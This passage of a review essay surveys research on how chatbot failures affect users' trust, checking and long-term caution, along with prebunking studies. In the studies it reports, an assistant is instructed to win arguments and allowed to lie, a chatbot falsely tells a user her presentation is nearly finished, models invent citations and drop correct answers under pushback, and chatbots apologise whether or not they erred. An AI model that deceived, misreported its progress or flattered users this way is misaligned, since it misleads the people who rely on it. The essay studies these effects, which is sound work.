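If good experience erodes caution, systems that fail less often should erode it faster. Dell'Acqua gives an economic argument for this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Checking takes effort, which people will make only if the AI leaves them unsure enough.

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 point, and checking the AI's answer subtracts 0.2 points but always reveals the right answer. Someone who checks gains 0.8 points on every decision. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, accepting its answers unchecked gains only 0.75 on average, so the person checks and gets everything right. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, accepting gains 0.85 on average, so the person stops checking and gets 15% of decisions wrong. The more accurate AI leads to worse decisions, even though the person chose rationally in both cases.

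Dell’Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a job that required mathematical ability. The correct answers were based on the applicants' scores on a real math test. Some recruiters worked without AI, and the others used a lower-quality, higher-quality or perfect AI. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI spent more time on the résumés, were less likely to accept its recommendation automatically, and improved as they went along. They were also more accurate than recruiters with the higher-quality AI. These effects came mostly from experienced recruiters.

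However, the loss of accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time with no AI, 75.4% with an AI described as 75% accurate, and 74.4% with one described as 85% accurate. On a separate measure that used the recruiters' confidence in their decisions, the gap between the two AI groups was only just significant. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

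Those figures also complicate the idea that the recruiters were inattentive. Accepting every recommendation from the better AI would have made them right about 85% of the time. They were right only 74% of the time, so they must have overruled it in at least 11% of cases, usually when it was right. Paying less attention would have made them more accurate in this task. The economic argument assumes that a person who checks will find the right answer, but these recruiters had only résumés to work from and mostly couldn't find it.

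The experiment is also only indirect evidence about whether caution fades, because Dell'Acqua told the recruiters in advance how good their AI was, so they didn't have to learn it from a run of correct answers. The results suggest that people who believe an AI is good put in less effort. The studies of recovery suggest how ordinary use could produce that belief.

Whether fading caution makes people worse off as models improve depends on how carefully they checked before. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and a user catches half of those errors, missing five. If the error rate falls to 2 in 100 and the user stops checking, they miss only two, so they are still better off. But a user who used to catch nine of the ten errors would go from missing one to missing two. Careful users therefore have the most to lose, along with anyone who responds to a better chatbot by using it for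 tasks where errors do more harm.

### When renewed trust is correct

Letting caution fade can also be good judgment. In the counting model, the drop to 72% was an overreaction, and the climb back to 90% corrected it. If the chatbot has since improved, the person who quit now underestimates it, as may someone who avoids a current model because of what an older one did in 2023. On this reading, the participants in the legal-case experiment were roughly right to return to an advisor that had erred and then performed well.

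This reply is right about many users, but it holds only if the system has improved, or at least done well, at the kind of task that failed. The bathing robot hadn't improved, and how well a system handles music doesn't show a user how well it will handle messages. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 dissertation that brings together the legal-case experiment and the logistics interviews, concludes that familiarity made people more tolerant of errors and that the resulting recovery of trust "may not always be appropriate."

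A user who accurately estimates a chatbot's reliability still has to decide whether to check its output. Suppose a chatbot now invents only one citation in a hundred, and a lawyer who knows this puts ten of its citations in every brief. Nearly one brief in ten will contain an invented case, so looking up all ten citations is still worth the lawyer's time.

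## The view that small failures teach people to tolerate failure

Inoculation protects whatever attitude a person already holds. McGuire's students already believed in yearly check-ups, and his treatment helped them keep that belief. Many chatbot users already believe that their chatbot is useful and mostly right, and an error challenges that belief. A small error, or a warning about one, would act as the vaccine if it came with a reason not to worry. A serious error later might then damage their trust less than it should.

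Suppose a chatbot gives a user the wrong closing time for a shop. The user, who has read that chatbots make mistakes, points out the error and gets an apology and the right time. Months later, the user finds a quotation the chatbot invented in a report they have already sent to a client. They think "it does that sometimes" and carry on as before. Companies have tried something similar with their own reputations. *Immunizing with information* (Weiler, Matt and Hess, 2021) cites earlier research in which inoculation messages sent before a crisis protected an organization's reputation afterward.

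### A warning before the chatbot fails

Weiler, Matt and Hess tested whether such a message would keep people using a chatbot after it failed. Their 558 participants, all in the UK, used a customer service chatbot for an online bank. They expected to do six banking tasks for 26 pence each. The chatbot handled the first two, a balance inquiry and a money transfer. The third was to find out when a credit card bill was due, but whatever participants typed, the chatbot replied that it hadn't understood.

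Participants then chose whether to do the remaining tasks with the chatbot or on the bank's website. The experiment ended there, but they didn't know that and thought their pay depended on the choice. Their choice is therefore better evidence about behavior than an answer to a question about what they would do.

Four of the five groups had read a message beforehand. It began with a warning that the chatbot wasn't perfect and might not recognize every command. The refutation, "But it's not inferior!", came next, with a statement that the chatbot understood either "60%" or "a lot" of commands (low performance) or "98%" or "almost all" of them (high performance). The message ended with advice to rephrase a request if the chatbot had trouble with it. The fifth group read no message.

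The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a number below 1 means lower odds of quitting. People who rated the chatbot's performance higher after the failure were less likely to quit (0.58), and so were people who trusted it more (0.54). The table shows the added effect of each message. In the last two columns, a number below 1 means that the message strengthened the link between a good rating and staying.

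| Message | Odds of quitting | Effect of rating its performance higher | Effect of trusting it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60%" | 1.24 | 0.60* | 1.17 |
| "A lot" | 1.05 | 1.47 | 0.54* |
| "98%" | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "Almost all" | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

In an experiment by Weiler and colleagues, no message significantly changed how many people quit the chatbot. The two messages admitting low performance strengthened the link between a good opinion of the chatbot and staying with it. They may therefore have helped to keep users who still thought well of it, but the stronger link also means that users who thought badly of it became more likely to leave. Weiler and colleagues conclude that such messages reduce the harm a failure does to continued use, which is a broader claim than these results support. Every participant saw the failure, so the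 experiment couldn't measure how much harm the failure itself did.

The researchers explain the two significant results with a theory that people process information in two ways, weighing it carefully on the central route and relying on quick impressions on the peripheral route. They treated performance ratings as a product of the central route and trust as a product of the peripheral route. They predicted that a number would prompt careful thought and work through performance ratings, while a phrase such as "a lot" would work through trust. The results match that prediction, but the researchers did not measure how carefully participants were thinking. The p-values were 0.031 and 0.049, and with eight such comparisons, neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple testing.

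The researchers also excluded 296 people, about a third of everyone who took part, who didn't finish or who failed checks, including one on whether they remembered the message. Ordinary users who skip past such a message would presumably respond to it even less.

The messages claiming high performance had no significant effect. One explanation in the paper is that a failure makes a claim of 98% performance look false, and users then discount whatever else they were told. If so, a company that wants to protect trust has a reason to admit weaknesses in advance.

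### From no answer to a false one

When the banking chatbot failed, users knew at once that they had no answer, and they lost at most 90 seconds and 26 pence. The advice to rephrase the question was sensible, because rephrasing sometimes helps when a chatbot hasn't understood. When a language model invents an answer, users may not know that anything has gone wrong, and rephrasing the question may only produce another invention. Users who tolerate this kind of failure may act on false information.

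Users who are new to AI may have the most trouble noticing failures. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent users, compared with 22.1% among highly fluent users, who push back more and so make failures visible. A message about failures can't make a failure less shocking to users who never notice it.

Continued use isn't necessarily overreliance, either, because someone who has been warned may stay with a chatbot and check its answers more carefully, which would be the best outcome. Weiler and colleagues couldn't measure this, because a chatbot that fails to answer leaves nothing to check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Unchanged trust could be a sign of tolerance, but many participants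 said they were generally confident in the system but also skeptical, and some trusted it less when more was at stake. People who already expected errors had no reason to change their opinion when they met one.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Among those who felt that AI had made them more capable, even consequential errors did not noticeably change how they used it. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and went on using the chatbot.

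A medical student in the same study asked a chatbot for investment advice and discovered only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. He laughed it off and said it had not made him more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. This is close to what the third view predicts, since his low expectations kept him using the chatbot without making him check its answers.

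But Beacock and colleagues give a simpler explanation for most such cases: users thought the benefits outweighed the errors. The business owner credited AI with helping her leave a religious cult, and a missing presentation was minor by comparison, so her loyalty can be explained without inoculation. The study also recruited only daily users, so it would have missed anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad failure.

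People with little trust in an AI model can still be persuaded by it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded people 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer.

### Apologies and explanations

A chatbot can also reassure users itself after an error. If its apology restores their trust but it remains just as likely to err, users end up trusting it more than its accuracy warrants.

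Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with "Drew," a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Either Drew itself, a web page, or a second chatbot called "Dr. Kerry" later corrected the claim. People gave up the false belief to about the same extent in all three cases. But they rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself and at about 4.8 when the correction came from elsewhere, an effect size of about 0.6.

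Some of that extra trust may be deserved, because a chatbot that catches its own errors is more useful than one that doesn't. But participants read more into the correction than that, with one concluding that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong." The researchers had planned both the error and the correction, so the correction was no evidence that Drew had learned anything. Participants rated Drew only at the end, so the experiment can't show whether self-correction restored all the trust lost because of the error.

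Other experiments changed only the chatbot's manner. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, showed 512 people a dialogue in which an AI doctor gave questionable advice about fish oil. Trust recovered more when the AI doctor took the blame, offered sympathy, or had a humanlike appearance. The questionnaire asked, among other things, whether the AI doctor was competent and reliable, though sympathy and a humanlike appearance are not evidence of either.

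Mou, Ye and Ma (2026), in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, measured behavior instead. In each of seven rounds, 132 students decided how many of 100 virtual coins to invest on a chatbot's advice, and the researchers arranged losses in the fourth and sixth. Students whose chatbot talked like a friend kept their investments steadier after the losses than students whose chatbot talked like a servant. The losses came in the same rounds for both groups. (Research assistants were secretly writing the chatbot's messages.)

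Explanations may matter less than they seem to. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) gave 294 Korean adults three rounds of hypothetical investment advice. Participants believed the advice came from either a human expert or an AI, and their trust was measured on a seven-point scale.

| Adviser's record | Trust after round 1 | Trust after round 3 |
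|---|---|---|
| No errors | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error in round 2, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error in round 2, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

The explanation helped trust recover between the second and third rounds, but people who received no explanation ended up trusting the adviser almost as much. Both groups trusted it more at the end than at the start, although the increase without an explanation narrowly missed statistical significance. The adviser's record makes this increase hard to justify, because anyone who expected it to be right more often than not should have trusted it less after one error in three rounds than after a single good recommendation. Familiarity probably explains much of the increase, since trust also rose when there were no errors.

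Invented sources may be harder to excuse. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people chatbot errors followed by a bare apology, an explanation or an expression of sympathy. People generally preferred explanations, but had no clear preference after a fabricated citation. They were also less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after a fabrication than after a time-zone mix-up. In every scenario the chatbot followed its apology with a correct answer, whereas a real chatbot may apologize for an invented citation and then offer another.

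A chatbot may sometimes apologize when it has made no error. Hill, Owen and Hough (2026), in *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, wrote instructions for a chatbot to identify its error, reassure the user and continue. In their test, the user objected to the first answer whether or not it contained a mistake. Separate instances of the same AI model then graded the replies on nine criteria, such as reassurance and tone, but none covered whether the new answer was correct. If a chatbot apologizes whenever a user objects, the apology doesn't help the user tell which answer to believe.

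### Fixes and repeated failures

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which merely notifying users of an update helped repair trust after failures. An announced fix seems like better evidence than an apology because it suggests that the system has changed, but the paper also cites a study in which users often kept their trust when an update had made the system worse. Chatbot users who assume a new version has fixed an old failure can't easily check whether it has.

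However, *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a review of research on robots, reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring trust as failures accumulate. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had offered no response.

These findings count against the third view, because if small failures taught tolerance, later ones should do less damage. But the robots failed repeatedly and visibly within a short time. A chatbot user may notice errors months apart, with an apology each time and many good answers in between. In that case, the apologies may keep working for much longer.

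Apologies, a friendly manner and news of an update can all raise trust even when accuracy doesn't improve. None of these experiments tested the third view directly by giving people a mild error with a reassuring explanation and later checking whether they were more likely to accept a hallucination.

### Where the three views disagree

The three views give different answers to five questions. Noticing comes first because an error that nobody recognizes can't teach caution or tolerance.

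| Question | Failures leave lasting caution | Caution fades | Failures teach tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do users notice failures? | Often enough to learn from them | Too seldom to offset the apparently good answers | Yes, but they excuse them |
| How long does resistance last? | For months, even through many good answers | Until good experience outweighs the failure | There is little to begin with, and less after each failure |
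| How far does the lesson generalize? | To other tasks and other kinds of error | Not far, while trust gained on easy tasks spreads to harder ones | Users extend their excuses from harmless errors to serious ones |
| Does distrust change behavior? | Users check more and accept fewer wrong answers | They do at first, then return to old habits | Users agree that AI makes mistakes and rely on it anyway |
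| What happens after publicized incidents? | The same mistake becomes rarer | Use or trust dips, then recovers | Each new incident gets a weaker reaction |

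## Whether users notice the failures

Chatbot users mostly have to find out for themselves when an answer is wrong, unlike the players in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game. The most direct test of whether users can do this is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, in which Cameron Jones and four colleagues had people take advice from an assistant that was repeatedly wrong for some of them.

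### An assistant with a bad record

Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated how sure they were. Most of the questions concerned physics, probability or logic. For example, if someone in a canoe floating in a swimming pool moves a rock from the canoe into the water, does the water level go up or down? It goes down, but only 19% of people in a preliminary test got this right. On average, participants got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

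Each participant then discussed five of the questions with the assistant, a language model, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, which established its track record, the assistant argued for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

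The table shows how often people ended up with the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: question they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: question they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: question they had right and were sure of | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
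| 3: question they had right and were sure of | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people followed the reliable assistant much more than the unreliable one. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 48% for the assistant that was always wrong and 38% for the reliable one was not statistically significant. The third experiment is the best evidence because the researchers randomly assigned who received feedback, whereas they had run the first two experiments at different times.

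The assistant also had a harder task in the third experiment. It always argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which participants had already answered correctly with 95% confidence on average. In the first two experiments, participants' confidence in their fifth answer averaged just over 20%. This probably explains why an assistant known to have failed four times still persuaded 61% of people in the first experiment but only 21% in the third.

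Feedback did not always make people more careful. In the third experiment, when the assistant with a perfect record gave its first wrong answer, 67% of people who had received feedback gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. They had learned which assistant to follow, but that didn't help them recognize its error. Since real chatbots are usually right, regular feedback might make users trust them more and become more likely to accept an occasional error.

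### Rejecting an answer without doubting the assistant

Even without feedback, participants did not accept everything the assistant told them. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, they switched to the assistant's answer in 81% of the disagreements where it was right and 48% of those where they were right. Yet by the fifth question, they followed it about as often as people whose assistant had always been right.

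Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, a user can reject a chatbot's wrong answer and learn nothing about how reliable the chatbot is. For example, someone might read a claim that doesn't sound right, ignore it and move on to the next question without establishing that the chatbot was wrong.

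People did notice the problem to some extent. At the end of the second experiment, they rated on a seven-point scale how often the assistant had said incorrect things. The assistant that was always wrong averaged 4.0, and the one that was always right averaged 3.0. Their answers to the fifth question showed no such difference.

The study's design made errors unusually hard to notice. Regardless of its accuracy, the assistant agreed with the participant on two of the first four questions and disagreed on two. The version that was always wrong endorsed two of the participant's mistakes and disputed two correct answers, while the version that was always right endorsed two correct answers and disputed two mistakes. Participants could therefore tell the versions apart only by the quality of the assistant's arguments.

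In everyday life, people's confident beliefs are probably right more often than they were here, where 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Users would notice sooner if a chatbot kept contradicting things they knew well. Jones and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people learned, without any feedback, how good a human advisor was. Those people may have relied on wildly implausible estimates, such as dating the US Constitution to 1450. A choice between two reasonable answers offers no such clue. The results therefore apply best to errors that look plausible, as most hallucinations do.

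### How much knowing the answer helps

To see when people resist false claims, the researchers pooled those conversations, across all their experiments, in which the assistant's record could not distort the comparison. When people were 50% confident in their original answer, the assistant was about equally persuasive whether it argued for the truth or a falsehood. When they were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth.

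The advantage came mostly from people who started with the correct answer. The assistant had an estimated 82% chance of talking them out of it if they were 50% confident and a 60% chance if they were 90% confident.

General knowledge of the subject didn't seem to help people resist persuasion. Those who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability got more questions right at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced," so few of these people were real experts, and the result is weak evidence of how a doctor would respond to medical advice. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade.

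Discussing a question with the assistant made its false claims more persuasive overall, though it also gave people some chance to spot them. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message stating the assistant's answer, with no reasons. The message persuaded 17% of them on the fifth question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. But without feedback, people who saw only the message were no more likely to resist wrong answers than right ones.

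### People as advisors

In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a newer model with human advisors. They recruited 386 adults online, had some of them play the advisor under the same instructions, and gave everyone who received advice feedback. People ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. Those figures cover all conversations, including those in which the advisor supported an answer the person already had.

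On the fifth question, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. An AI that had always been right before then persuaded 90% of participants, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. Human advisors with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant.

This result may simply reflect the AI's better arguments, although the paper describes it as greater trust in AI. The human advisors had to defend answers to hard questions they often didn't understand. Even when they had the correct answer to defend, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One human advisor, for example, wrote that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity." A listener who hears a bad explanation for a correct answer has little reason to trust the advisor next time.

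The first conversation is better evidence of users' initial attitudes to the AI. Before it had any track record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisors persuaded 50%. Trust in the AI seems to start high, so users rely on it without first seeing a long run of good answers and need evidence of errors before they stop.

### Would ordinary users notice more?

The results without feedback all come from psychology students at one American university, whose average age was about 21. They earned nothing for correct answers and had only five short conversations in a single session. Older users with more at stake might have been more alert.

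In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let them consult a chatbot. They had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. In their first experiment, with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot adopted its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident at the end, which suggests that many of the errors went unnoticed.

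Another of their experiments involved 450 adults recruited online. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people who received neither money nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%, so they were more discerning, not just more distrustful.

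But Shaw and Nave always combined the feedback with the money, so the experiment can't show which helped. The money may have mattered a lot, because the same people also did better on a puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot (64% correct against 42%). They may have caught more errors because they worked harder on every puzzle. Even so, they followed more than half of the wrong answers they received.

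Another concern is that Jones and colleagues told their assistant to win the argument and allowed it to lie. A real chatbot has no such instructions and may back down when challenged. Even this assistant, when it had to defend a falsehood, gave up its position 11% of the time if the participant had disagreed from the start and 3% if the participant had agreed. Pushing back may therefore expose some errors, but it is an unreliable test because chatbots also back down when they are right. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites research in which models often dropped correct answers after users challenged them.

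The instruction to lie also made the task easier in one respect, because an assistant that is wrong in every conversation gives people many more chances to notice than a chatbot that is wrong once in fifty answers. If people can't identify the lying assistant without feedback, they will probably find it even harder to identify one that is rarely wrong.

Experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) suggest that people accept wrong answers even when the AI isn't trying to persuade them. The researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always allowed "I don't know" as an answer. In the first experiment, some participants could consult a live model, which got almost all of these questions wrong without being told to. People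 without the model chose "I don't know" 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it.

A later experiment had the AI give wrong answers prepared in advance. People with access to the AI were right 10% of the time, compared with 28% without it, but their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying them ten cents for each correct answer and deducting ten for each wrong one raised accuracy with the AI only to 17%. The results suggest another reason why errors stay hidden. People who realize they don't know an answer have a reason to look it up, but they may no longer feel the need once the AI has given them one.

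### What people remember noticing

Surveys look more encouraging. Around the end of 2024, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% recalled a hallucination, 18% said they had never had one, and 14% weren't sure. About half reported at least a small loss of trust.

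These figures can't show how many errors people missed, since nobody can report an error they never noticed. Suppose each user has received 20 wrong answers from a chatbot and has a 5% chance of noticing each one. A survey would find that about 64% of these users recalled a hallucination, much as this one did, even though they had missed 19 of the 20 on average. The 18% who recalled none may have used the chatbot only for tasks it rarely gets wrong, or they may have been the worst at spotting errors.

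The figures for trust have a similar problem, because the survey showed participants an example of a hallucination and some lost trust only when they saw it. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." Another had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts and now wondered whether to stop using it. These people had apparently used chatbots without realizing that such errors happened until the survey showed them one. That suggests a publicized failure could still alarm some users, at least for a while.

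In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of participants said they always verified what the chatbot told them, but some of them also admitted to accepting its summaries without question. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether those who lost trust later regained it.

By 2025, most people knew that AI makes mistakes. In Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 70% of 1,503 American adults said that it does so at least sometimes. When asked whether they check its output, 75% of those who gave a relevant answer said they did at least sometimes, and several said they had started after catching errors. Others said they had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the AI.

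Of those who answered, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this method fails when all the errors are hard to detect. It also depends heavily on what the user already knows.

### Errors in familiar and unfamiliar subjects

In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One noticed errors on topics they were already researching. Another sometimes suspected an error because the wording seemed odd, which won't help much when a chatbot writes well. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* similarly concludes that students caught obvious mistakes in familiar subjects but seemed to miss subtle ones in unfamiliar subjects, where they most needed help. Neither study can measure missed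 errors, but the experiments on confidence suggest a similar conclusion.

Polished work may make errors even harder to notice. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* analyzed conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. When Claude produced finished work, such as a document or program, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. These differences are small, and some users may have checked the work outside the conversation, but the findings are based on observed behavior rather than self-reports.

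People therefore notice a chatbot's errors most easily when they already know the answer and need its help least. This can give them a false picture of where it fails. Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot 100 questions about tax and 100 about medicine, and it gets 10 wrong in each subject. The accountant recognizes most of the tax errors but almost none of the medical ones.

| Subject | Wrong answers | Errors noticed | Actual reliability | Apparent reliability |
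|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 10 | 8 | 90% | 92% |
| Medicine | 10 | 1 | 90% | 99% |

The accountant gets the impression that the chatbot makes eight times as many mistakes about tax as about medicine. If they use that impression to decide what to check, they will look up the tax answers, most of which they could have judged without help, and trust the medical ones without checking.

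## How long induced resistance lasts

Most experiments on AI failures end within a few hours, so they can't show whether users are still more careful a month later. Researchers who study prebunking have measured how its protection fades over weeks and months. Their results probably overstate what a news story about a chatbot can achieve, because the researchers designed their messages to teach. The protection also faded even though participants saw no run of good chatbot answers to win back their trust.

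### A month of decay

The largest set of measurements comes from Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. They registered their predictions, then ran five experiments with 11,759 people in the United States, measuring resistance right after an inoculation or about 10 or 30 days later.

In the first experiment, 1,825 people estimated what share of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. The correct answer is 97%. Some participants read a message that described this consensus and warned about false petitions, while a control group sorted words. Before giving a final estimate, everyone saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. Among participants who did all of this in one sitting, the control group's average estimate fell from 84% to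 80%, while the average for the group that read the message rose from 85% to 92%. Other participants saw the petition only after a delay. Each person took the final test once, so nobody could learn from an earlier one.

The second experiment used *Bad News*, a game in which players spread fake news and learn six manipulation techniques. The last three used a short video about emotionally manipulative language. The table shows effect sizes compared with people who received no inoculation. The video figures come from the fifth experiment.

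| Inoculation | Right after | After 8–9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the climate consensus | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 |

About 38% of the text's effect remained after 29 days. At first, the average inoculated person did better than roughly 77% of the control group, and a month later better than about 61%. The researchers had expected the effect to be gone by then.

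Most of the loss came early. The text lost nearly half of its effect in the first 8 days and only another 0.10 in the next three weeks. If the effect had kept halving at the initial rate, about 0.07 would have been left at the end. Maertens and colleagues compare this pattern to the curve for forgetting other learned material. The early loss also counts against McGuire's idea that resistance needs time to develop, although a test on day 8 would miss a rise that lasted only a day or two.

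The game's effect fell faster, to about 31% of its original size after 9 days, and was no longer statistically significant. More people dropped out than the researchers had planned for, which left an average of 135 per group instead of 220. The data at 9 days were compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of 0.5, which would be most of the original.

One explanation for the difference is that the text prepared people for a specific claim, which is easier to remember and recognize than six general techniques. The medium may matter less than what was taught. Maertens and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a text and a game both taught techniques, and the text's effect faded faster.

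The video's effect seems to have lasted best, with 78% left after a month. But the initial effect (0.30) comes from all 5,703 people who took the first test, and the later one (0.23) from only the 2,220 who completed all three sessions and may have been unusually conscientious. A more important reason for doubt is that the researchers tested everyone right after the first video, which gave them practice at spotting manipulation. In an earlier video experiment, separate groups took the test either immediately or two weeks later. According to Maertens and colleagues, without a booster the video's effect stopped being statistically significant within two weeks.

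### When the test is part of the treatment

In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (2024), Capewell, Maertens and colleagues showed participants an inoculation video, then had some of them rate a set of social media posts. Two days later, the people who had rated posts were still better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones, with an effect size of 0.42. The effect was 0.01 among those who had only watched the video. In a second study, which used a game, the results were very similar, and the immediate test strengthened people's memory of the lessons.

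The readers of the climate text took no immediate test and still showed some resistance a month later, so Capewell and colleagues' conclusion that people must rehearse and apply a lesson for it to last is probably too strong as a general rule. But those readers needed to remember only one fact about one subject. A person who has to recognize a technique in new material seems to need practice, and may lose nearly all the benefit within two days without it.

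An earlier paper by Maertens and three colleagues, *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), suggests that repeated practice can preserve an effect for months. Participants played either *Bad News* or Tetris, then rated how reliable various headlines were. In one experiment, they repeated the test at regular intervals for three months. In another, they took it right after playing and not again for two months. The table shows average ratings for fake headlines, from Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020), *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*. Lower ratings mean more resistance.

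| Game and schedule | Before playing | Right after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, regular tests for three months | 3.29 | 2.68 | 2.49 |
| Tetris, regular tests for three months | 3.47 | 3.39 | 3.20 |
| *Bad News*, no tests for two months | 3.14 | 2.64 | 2.90 |
| Tetris, no tests for two months | 3.41 | 3.34 | 3.32 |

With regular tests, ratings had fallen by 0.53 more among *Bad News* players than among Tetris players, both right after the game and three months later. Without regular tests, the difference shrank from 0.42 to 0.15, about a third of its original size, and was no longer significant. A third experiment found that people had not simply memorized their answers to particular headlines.

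The experiments were small, with 118 and 110 people finishing them, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two schedules. Still, the comparison fits the results of Capewell and colleagues. It also suggests that a single test has a limited benefit, because players in the second experiment practiced right after the game and still lost most of the effect.

Many published studies of inoculation don't show how long the effect lasts. For example, Lewandowsky and Yesilada (2021), in *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, showed 591 people an extremist video immediately after a five-minute training video or an unrelated one. The training worked, but the experiment covered only the half-hour session. They cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains as evidence that inoculation decays over weeks, and Maertens and colleagues cite it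 for signs of decay from about two weeks. A newer meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, notes that most studies still don't track how the effect declines. Studies that tested the same people several times may overestimate how long the effect would last in ordinary life, where people aren't repeatedly tested.

### Forgetting the lesson or losing the will

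Resistance might fade because people forget what they learned or because they stop caring. The classical theory emphasizes that a threat motivates people to defend themselves, and that the protection weakens as this motivation fades. A rival account treats inoculation like any other learning, so it lasts as long as people remember the content. Motivation and memory can also work together if motivated people learn more.

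Another alarming story about chatbots might be enough to make users careful again if they have stopped caring, but if they have forgotten what goes wrong and how to check for it, the story would have to remind them.

Maertens and colleagues measured both memory and motivation. Their memory test had 12 questions about the inoculation message, such as whether it had dealt with false petitions. To measure motivation, they asked people how much they agreed, for example, that thinking about misinformation motivated them to resist it. Memory was the best predictor of resistance in the text, game and video experiments. Motivation was also directly linked to resistance in the text experiment, but in the game experiment it mattered only through its link with memory.

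The memory questions formed a less consistent scale than the motivation questions. Such noise usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so memory may matter even more than the results indicate. But people who remember a message well may just be more attentive, and so would also do well on the resistance test. In the climate experiment, the memory and resistance tests overlap, because someone who remembered what the message said about the consensus could give a high estimate of it without having learned to resist anything.

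Boosters are a better test because the researchers assigned them at random. In the last video experiment, participants watched a second video about 9 days after the first. One version repeated the original. Another used emotional music and warned of manipulation without explaining how it works. A third left out the warning and explained again how to recognize emotional manipulation. The second and third columns compare each group with people whose second video was unrelated. The last column compares all of these groups with people who received no inoculation.

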